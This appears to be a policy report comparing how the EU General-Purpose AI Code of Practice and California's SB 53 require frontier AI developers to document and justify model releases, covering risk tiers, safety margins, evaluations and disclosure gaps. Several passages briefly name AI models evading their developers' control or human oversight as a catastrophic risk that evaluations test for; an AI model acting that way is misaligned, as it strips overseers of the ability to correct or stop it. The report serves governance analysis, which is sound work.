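# Duties to Justify AI Model Releases under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

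## The two laws and the documents they call for

Two laws require developers of the most capable AI models to document how they assessed the risk of severe harm from a model they release. One is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose rules for these models took effect in August 2025. Most of the companies concerned comply with it through a voluntary rulebook, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The other is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Under the EU Code, a company must justify to the regulator in detail why it considers a model's risks acceptable. SB 53 requires large companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not require a justification.

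### Models, tests and documents

The industry uses the term "frontier model" for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data rather than programming each ability, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do, including things nobody intended. For instance, the skill that lets a model repair a company's software also helps it find security flaws that an attacker could exploit.

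A dangerous capability evaluation tests for abilities of that kind. It typically covers help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to evade its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language guide from a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists the main methods. They include question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), and studies of how much a model improves what people can do. In these studies, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference between their results measures what the model adds. When the real task would be too dangerous, testers use a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills.

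A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". When elicitation is poor, a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

To decide whether test results justify releasing a model, developers write a safety framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit severe risks. It sets out in advance which levels of ability would be cause for concern, which safeguards each level requires, and who decides. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon until it has put filters on the model's answers and tightened security around the model. The EU Code calls this document a Safety and Security Framework, and SB 53 calls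 it a frontier AI framework. Companies were writing them before either law applied. The California legislature noted in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

A system card, by contrast, covers a particular model. The developer publishes it at release to describe the tests, the risks they found and the safeguards in place. Anyone who wants to check a release decision needs the standard from the framework, the evidence from the system card, and the company's explanation of why the evidence meets the standard. The explanation is the easiest of the three for a company to leave out.

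### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

In the EU, the binding rule is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also gives. The European Commission applies the rules to any company that places a model on the EU market,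 wherever the company is based. Open-source release does not exempt a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 55 imposes four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers;
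- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The requirement to justify releasing a model comes from the Code of Practice, not from the article. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk. A company that has signed the Code (a signatory) must identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable by criteria set out in its own framework. It may go ahead only if they are. It must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), which contains the justification, and in some cases publish a shortened version (the public summary).

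The Code is voluntary. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls it an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance, and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, agrees. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter describe it, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, as "a way of complying" with part of the Act. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical specification that will carry a legal presumption of conformity. Providers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

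The duty to justify a release therefore comes only indirectly from the Act, which requires every provider in the class to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under the Code, a company that signs must do this through a particular kind of written argument. A company that does not sign must still demonstrate compliance to the Commission, but no published rule specifies what the demonstration must contain.

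The same gap affects signatories that write a poor justification. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the current wording of the provision on fines, which penalises infringements of the Act and failures to cooperate with the Commission but does not mention breaches of the Code as such. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but to fine a company for a thin Model Report, it would presumably have to show that the thinness amounts to a failure under Article 55. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would risk losing the lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

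### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission's list named 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI appeared separately because it had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta was the most prominent American developer missing from the list. Soares (2026) had reported at the end of July, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that Meta had not signed. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also absent.

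Many of the 21 signatories do not owe Model Reports because they are small firms with no model in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter is optional for them. The share of frontier developers that have joined matters more, and the Commission puts it at "most of the relevant providers" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The list can still change, since the Code has no deadline for signing.

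### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States.

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt an existing model). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve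 as that report. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a safety framework.

California's compute threshold is ten times the European one. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall within the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside SB 53. The California figure may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

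The two laws also differ in the harms they cover. Catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
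- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A harm that builds up over many small events, such as the erosion of fundamental rights, could count as a systemic risk in the EU but could not meet California's single-incident test. A company that fully accounts for catastrophic risk under California's law may therefore have covered only part of what it must assess for the EU.

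SB 53 directly requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, without an intermediate code. A developer that breaches its own framework therefore breaks the law. Because the state does not set the thresholds, a company that writes a vague framework runs less legal risk than one that writes a precise one, since there is less in it to breach. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

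### Dates and penalties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 begins to apply; models released from this day on must comply |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

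The European duties thus existed for a year without sanctions. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems. The amendment did not postpone the start of enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted during the negotiations that the proposed delay would not directly affect the AI Office's enforcement powers.

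The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which applies only to large developers and which only the Attorney General can sue for. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is just under 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

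The European Commission can also order a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and developers may fear these orders more than fines. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

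Neither law sets a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. Each developer chooses its own criteria, tests its model against them and draws a conclusion. People outside the company rely largely on its filings (the documents it publishes or submits under the two laws) to judge whether the conclusion follows. Can a reader of those filings retrace how the company got from its test results to its decision to release the model, or learn only that the company considered the decision sound?

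## The EU Code's demand for a detailed justification

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must justify each release in two documents, its safety framework and its Model Report. The Code sets out the rules for both in numbered "measures", which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

### Risk tiers

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers for the systemic risks it has identified. A risk tier is a level of danger, set mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier for each risk must lie beyond the model's present abilities. Otherwise, a model could pass the highest tier, and the company would have no further limit to test it against.

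A company must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. For any other risk, the company may choose a different kind of criterion if tiers do not suit that risk.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives an example of measurable tiers. The first cyber tier begins when a model can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the second begins at 40 hours. Before selling a model in the first tier, the template's fictional developer must check the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber abilities, monitor for misuse, train the model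 to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers or safeguards, and that the safeguards may not be enough.

Few companies were this specific when the Code came out. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, which rates developers' safety frameworks, said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that no developer had stated in advance, for all of its risks, the test score at which it would stop. He gave the talk the month after the Code was published.

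Measure 4.1 also requires a company to justify its criteria by explaining how they ensure that each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. Overall risk is harder to justify because a model might fall just short of the tier on several risks at once. METR points out that the Code requires a process for judging overall risk but does not specify one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers' frameworks often omit the criteria for this judgement or leave them implicit. Marta Ziosi was one of the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code.

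A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. By then it may have seen test results, and the Code does not forbid it to revise its criteria in response, although it must record how and why in a changelog. Campos described a case from before the Code applied, in which Anthropic narrowed the definition of one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered threats from insiders. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed, but Campos suspected that the company was also not ready to meet the original standard. Such a change would now come too late if the two-week deadline also covers revisions, but the Code does not make clear whether it does.

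### The safety margin

When a company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin. Measure 4.1 lists what the margin has to take into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as gains in the model's abilities after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a record of inaccurate assessments in the past;
- safeguards that may fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

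The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the Code gives no figure and no formula.

Suppose a model enters a company's cyber tier by scoring at least 50 percent on a set of hacking tasks. Under its framework, the company can't sell a model in that tier without identity checks on users and filters on the model's answers. If a new model scores 38 percent, the company could, based on that result alone, release it without those safeguards.

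However, the testers had little time to try different tools and instructions, so the company adds 8 points for weak elicitation. It adds another 5 for later gains, since customers will connect the model to software that the testers did not have. The adjusted score is 38 + 8 + 5 = 51 percent, one point inside the tier. The 13-point margin reverses the decision, and the company cannot release the model as it stands.

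If the company had allowed 6 points for weak elicitation instead of 8, the adjusted score would have been 49 percent and the release could have gone ahead. Someone who saw only the 38 and the 50 would think the model was well below the limit. To check the decision, a reader needs both allowances and the reasons for them. For example, the company might show that the scores of its earlier models rose by about 8 points when outside specialists tested them again.

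The example doesn't account for safeguards failing, because the score measures only what the model can do. If the company relies on filters to make the risk acceptable, it also has to account for users who get around them.

The Code does not require arithmetic of this kind. A company may even express its estimate of a risk's probability and severity as a word such as "moderate". The passage on safety margins in METR's template covers the same sources of error as the Code and also gives no figure. A company could adopt similar wording and still leave readers unable to tell how cautious it had been. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often fail to build in the required margins when they apply their thresholds.

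Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, use or sell a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The company in the example would install its identity checks and filters, test whether determined users can get around them, and then decide again. Campos reads the measure as ruling out an option in Anthropic's policy at the time, which allowed Anthropic to proceed with a temporary safeguard in place of an unfinished one.

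### The reasons for proceeding

Everything so far could take place inside the company. Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", requires the company to write the argument down in the Model Report. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
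- a description of how the company made the decision, including whether independent evaluators or other outsiders, such as governments, informed it.

The justification must connect the test results to the criteria. In the invented example, the company would have to explain why it allowed 8 points and 5 points, and why identity checks and filters make a model with an adjusted score of 51 percent acceptable. Campos described companies' earlier justifications as "a bit vibes based," with a developer listing ten benchmarks and concluding that the model seemed fine.

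The second item makes the argument easier to test later. The company might write that its justification would fail if someone found a reliable way around the filters. If someone then did, the company could not easily claim that this was irrelevant. A vaguer condition, such as "a significant change in the threat landscape", would commit it to much less.

If independent evaluators tested the model, the company must state in its report whether and how their findings influenced its release decision. The measure does not expressly require the company to record disagreement among its staff, so the report could be similar whether the decision was contested or unanimous.

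The Code does not define "detailed" or prescribe a form for the justification. One candidate is the safety case used in other industries, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers have begun to write safety cases for particular risks. They also warn that the method comes from mature technologies and is less useful when risks are numerous or hard to model. A well-organised argument can give a false sense of safety if it omits a danger nobody thought of.

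### The evidence behind the reasons

Measure 7.3 requires information that can be used to check the justification. A company must report all model evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, not only the reassuring ones. It must also describe how it ran and scored each test, and how the results compare with human performance (where applicable), across model versions, and across test settings.

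The report must explain how the company elicited the model's abilities. An appendix to the Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and to match the conditions in which the company expects people to use it. If customers will run the model with a web browser and a programming environment, a test without those tools does not meet the standard. The company must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which lets readers see how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards.

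For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also include any test runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks. The samples can reveal problems that are not visible in a score. In the invented example, they might show that the model failed some hacking tasks only because the test software crashed, in which case the 38 percent would understate its ability.

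Five samples are enough to catch common faults but not rare ones. Five random samples would miss a fault that spoiled half of all runs about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03), and one that spoiled a tenth of runs about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Campos praised the requirement as a light check that spares companies from handing over whole test sets. When a listener asked how anyone would know the samples were random, Campos answered that a company could break the rule, but repeated violations would probably be discovered.

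The company must also describe its safeguards and their limitations. It must attach or link any available reports from the independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must justify the absence. The Code allows this only if the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

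### Updates and late reports

The justification has to remain true after the release. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The clearest ground is that one of the conditions the company itself listed has come about. A company that lists few conditions does not escape the duty, however, because the Code gives further examples:

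- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use;
- people use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings cast doubt on the original tests, or much better tests have appeared.

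When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed version on the market. In other cases it must complete them within "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

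Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the first report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding under Measure 7.2 and any information about how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

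A company that uses the extension can therefore supply the evidence after the release, but before the release it must complete its assessment and write down its justification, its safety margins and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. This is stricter than earlier practice. Campos recalled that Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, which left outsiders unsure whether the company had run the tests in time.

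Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The AI Office can request these descriptions, for example when a justification seems to lack detail. The company must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment.

### What the public receives

The rules on publication are much weaker. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. A company could argue that publication would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full report. But outside researchers may notice errors that the Office overlooks, and a summary that helps them do so contributes to assessing the risk.

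If a company publishes a summary, the measure requires it to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. It does not require the summary to include the reasons for proceeding.

| Material | Full Model Report for the AI Office | Named minimum for a public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods | High-level description |
| Samples from the tests | At least five per relevant evaluation | None |
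| Safeguards | Description of each, with limitations of safety measures | High-level description |
| Why the risks are acceptable | Detailed justification, with safety margins | None |
| When the justification would fail | Foreseeable conditions | None |
| How the company decided | Description, including outside input | None |

Companies may publish more than the list requires. The measure does not explicitly require the summary to include the reasons, though one could argue that a proper summary must, since the reasons are central to the report. It also allows companies to remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

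In the invented example, a public summary could truthfully report that the model scored 38 percent on the hacking test and that the company checks users' identities and filters answers. But readers would not learn that the company had treated the model as having reached the tier, or that the safeguards were a condition of releasing it. Campos expected companies to keep their risk estimates out of public summaries to avoid bad publicity.

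A company does not have to publish a summary at all for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To use this exemption, it compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must meet several conditions:

- it does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
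- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Campos explained the exemption's purpose using Anthropic's models as an example. If the company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it should not have to repeat most of the work for the two smaller models. The exemption also removes the duty to have independent evaluators test the model, but it is of little use for a new flagship, because a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors cannot meet the condition on benchmark scores.

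The weak point of the exemption is the choice of reference model. A company can use a model that has been through the Code's full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. It can also use one that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, if the company knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had a Model Report, so a company could release a new model without a public summary by relying on an older one that it had never justified under the Code. It would still have to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why both models meet the conditions, but the public might not find out that the company had used the exemption.

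### The objection from self-set criteria

Companies make most of the judgements in this procedure. They set the tiers, choose the size of the margin and decide how much explanation is enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over. Martino Lena concedes that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria, but argues that it leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. A company can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little.

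Martino Lena also argues, partly from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, that companies present value judgements as technical choices. The 8-point allowance in the invented example is partly a value judgement. A larger allowance raises the risk of burdening a harmless model with safeguards, while a smaller one raises the risk of releasing a dangerous model without them. Better tests can narrow the range of plausible figures, but they cannot settle which error the company should try harder to avoid.

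Under the Code, an AI developer chooses the standard its model must meet and also argues that the model meets it. The standard usually describes an ability rather than a probability of harm. Other industries do not leave that choice to the manufacturer. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets that limit.

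Separate standards also make companies hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so a regulator cannot easily tell whether one model is riskier than another or its developer only tested it differently.

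Campos offered a partial answer more than a year before Martino Lena's article. The Code places a general duty to keep risks acceptable above the specific measures, which serve that duty. According to Campos, this makes the measures harder to game, because a company cannot satisfy one in a way that defeats the overall goal. The Code's recitals (its introductory principles) support this reading, since they require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

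Suppose the invented company moved the start of its cyber tier from 50 percent to 95 percent. The new tier would still be measurable, and the model would not have reached it. But the company would have to explain how a limit of 95 percent keeps the risk of large-scale cyberattacks acceptable. If models that score 60 percent can already carry out such attacks, the company would have no good explanation, and the AI Office could reject the criterion even though it fits the literal description of a tier.

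This works well against plainly evasive criteria. It works less well against a merely thin justification, or when a company chooses between two defensible figures, such as 6 points and 8. The overall goal does not determine which figure is right, and the company's choice stands unless someone with access to the full report challenges it. Campos was not confident that someone always would, and expected the least careful companies to do the minimum and the EU to struggle to stop them on its own.

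The AI Office appears willing to question the companies' criteria. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company may consider advancing its models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This guidance limits how a company may apply its own criteria, but it falls well short of a common standard.

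Martino Lena does not propose a common standard either, arguing that the technology changes too fast for regulators to fix one. Lena proposes instead that the AI Office maintain a public list of the stages in a model's development at which companies have to make value judgements. Each company would then state what it had decided at each stage and on what principles. The invented company could still choose an allowance of 8 points or 6, but it would have to identify the figure as a judgement, and the Office could compare it with other companies' allowances.

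## What SB 53 requires a transparency report to say

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish what it assessed and what it found, but not why it decided to release the model. The rules are in California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, which Public.Law reproduces in full. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law are similar to SB 53.

### The contents of the report

Under subdivision (c), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. The report must contain:

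- the address of the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Apart from the restrictions on use, which might forbid work on weapons, nothing in this list concerns risk. A developer could complete it without having tested the model at all. A large developer must add summaries of:

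- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for the model.

The four items cover the evidence, the people who gathered it and the company's actions. They do not include the company's reasons for concluding that the evidence supports releasing the model.

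The invented company from the discussion of the EU Code had a model that scored 38 percent on a set of hacking tasks. Adding a 13-point safety margin raised the score to 51 percent, just above the 50 percent at which the company's framework requires extra safeguards. In California, the company might report that it tested the model's hacking skills, that the model scored 38 percent, that an outside firm ran some of the tests, and that the company installed identity checks and filters after its safety committee reviewed the results. This would plausibly cover all four summaries, but readers would not learn why the company thought the filters were strong enough, or that a slightly smaller margin would have made them unnecessary.

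One could argue that the result of the assessment was 51 percent, not 38, because the company based its decision on the adjusted score. On that reading, the company would have to publish the 51 percent score but still would not have to explain the 13-point adjustment.

The summary of "other steps" comes closest to a reason for the release. If a company's framework requires a written justification for each release, writing one is a step the company took, and the report should mention it. But the summary can mention the justification without repeating its contents. The law does not define "summary" or set a minimum length. It encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures, but expressly does not require them to.

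A developer can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, and doesn't need to write a separate one for California. A system card that left out the results of the risk assessments would not be enough. Combining the documents saves companies from publishing the same material twice, but it makes the reports harder to check. The law doesn't require a developer to mark which passages of a long system card are the four summaries, so a reader who can't find one has to work out whether it is missing or under another heading.

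Developers also have some control over when they must publish a report. An updated model needs one only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and the law leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

### An indirect duty to justify

Although section 22757.12 does not ask for reasons, one could argue that several of its provisions together amount to a duty to have them:

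1. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, as part of the decision to deploy a model.
2. The developer must comply with its framework.
3. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

If these premises are right, a company must consider safeguards before it can lawfully release a model. It must carry out the review its framework describes, and it can't review whether safeguards are adequate without some reason for thinking they are or aren't.

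This argument works well when the framework is specific. Suppose the invented company's framework prohibits releasing any model in the cyber tier until outside testers have spent a month trying to get around the filters and the safety committee has found in writing that the filters held. If the company released such a model after a week of testing, it would breach its framework, and any claim in its transparency report to have followed it would be false. The Attorney General would have to show only that the company had not done what it promised, not that the model was dangerous. A 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex relies on this duty of developers to comply with their own frameworks.

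The ban on misleading statements might also force a developer to give some explanation. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it applies to all frontier developers, not just large ones. If the invented company printed its model's 38 percent next to the limit of 50, readers would conclude that the model had not reached the tier, although the company had treated it as if it had. Both numbers would be accurate, but together they would arguably mislead. The safest way to avoid this would be to publish the adjusted score and explain where it came from.

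SB 53 requires a company to carry out a review and be truthful about it, but it does not generally require the company to justify a release by publishing the reasons that persuaded the reviewers. If the company's framework promises to publish its reasons for each release, however, the company must do so, because SB 53 requires it to comply with the whole framework.

A vague framework weakens the argument further. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the review, and a company might write that its leadership considers all relevant evidence and releases a model only when satisfied with the safeguards. That describes an approach, but to comply with it, the leadership would only need to meet and conclude that the safeguards were satisfactory. An outsider would struggle to prove that it had not done so.

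The law also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim gets no protection. If the invented company called its filters adequate after a week of competent testing, and someone got around them a month later, the exemption could help, because the company could say that it had believed its statement and had grounds for it. A court would have to examine those grounds to decide whether the statement was reasonable, so the company's reasons might come out in a lawsuit long after the release, even though it never had to publish them.

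The exemption covers only statements. A company that misread its own framework and skipped a required test might have a defence against a charge of making a false statement, but it would still have failed to comply with the framework.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers would then know, for example, that the developer had removed something about the design of its filters. But these rules cover only material cut from a document. If the developer leaves the same material out of a summary from the start, it does not have to disclose the omission. SB 53 does not require developers to give their reasons for a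 release, so they can leave those reasons out without redacting anything.

The Legislature states in its findings (in AGORA's copy of the bill) that SB 53 is meant to create more transparency, but that safety will also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Section 22757.12 does not turn that hope into a requirement.

### Changes to the framework

The word "justification" appears twice in section 22757.12, once for redactions and once for changes to a framework. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so developers have to judge for themselves whether a change is material.

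This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a reason for a release, because companies sometimes change their standards when a new model is about to fail them. Suppose the invented company raises the threshold for its cyber tier from 50 to 60 percent, so that its model, with an adjusted score of 51, no longer needs the extra safeguards. The justification for the new threshold would then be most of the justification for the release.

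The deadline limits how useful this is, because the law does not expressly require the company to publish a change to its framework before releasing the model. The company could change the framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework and the justification on 31 March. For four weeks, customers would use the model while the company's website still showed the old limit. The company would have to word its transparency report carefully during that time, since a claim to have followed the framework could mislead readers who knew only the old version.

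The EU Code, by contrast, requires a finished framework two weeks before a model goes on the market. The difference would have mattered for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic narrowed a security standard only days before releasing it. If SB 53's 30-day rule had applied then and the change had counted as material, Anthropic could have waited until about three weeks after the release to justify it.

### The clause that lawmakers removed

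For part of the summer of 2025, SB 53 included a clause that would have required developers to publish their reasons. The idea came from a group of experts that Governor Newsom had convened after he vetoed SB 1047. In their June 2025 report, they argued that transparency about safety cases would clarify how developers justify their decisions. One of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, joined allied groups in citing this passage as the basis for the clause. Their letter appears in the July analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

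In the draft of 8 July, the clause applied only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk". In that case, the developer had to publish its reasoning, how it reached the decision, and any limitations in the assessments it had relied on. The clause would rarely have applied, because a company that concluded its model posed such a risk would probably not have released it. If it had, it would have had to begin its explanation by admitting the risk. A company that concluded its model was safe would not have had to give the public any reasons, although this is the conclusion that outsiders would most want to check.

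Amendments agreed in committee on 16 July removed the condition, so developers would have had to give their reasoning for every deployment. The amendments would also have required them to explain why the information they gathered "leads to the stated results". The invented company would have had to explain how it concluded from a score of 38 percent that the model was in the cyber tier, and why it released the model anyway. This was close to the EU Code's requirement to give reasons for proceeding, although the bill did not mention safety margins or the conditions under which the reasoning would fail. The bill would have gone further than the Code by making the reasoning public.

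One weakness of the clause was that a developer could reuse the same answer for several models in a row if its rationale had not materially changed. Still, on 20 August the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) listed the developer's reasoning for deploying a new model among the required contents of a transparency report, without mentioning any conditions. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), which scored the bill later that month, also counted the reasoning behind deployment decisions as a requirement.

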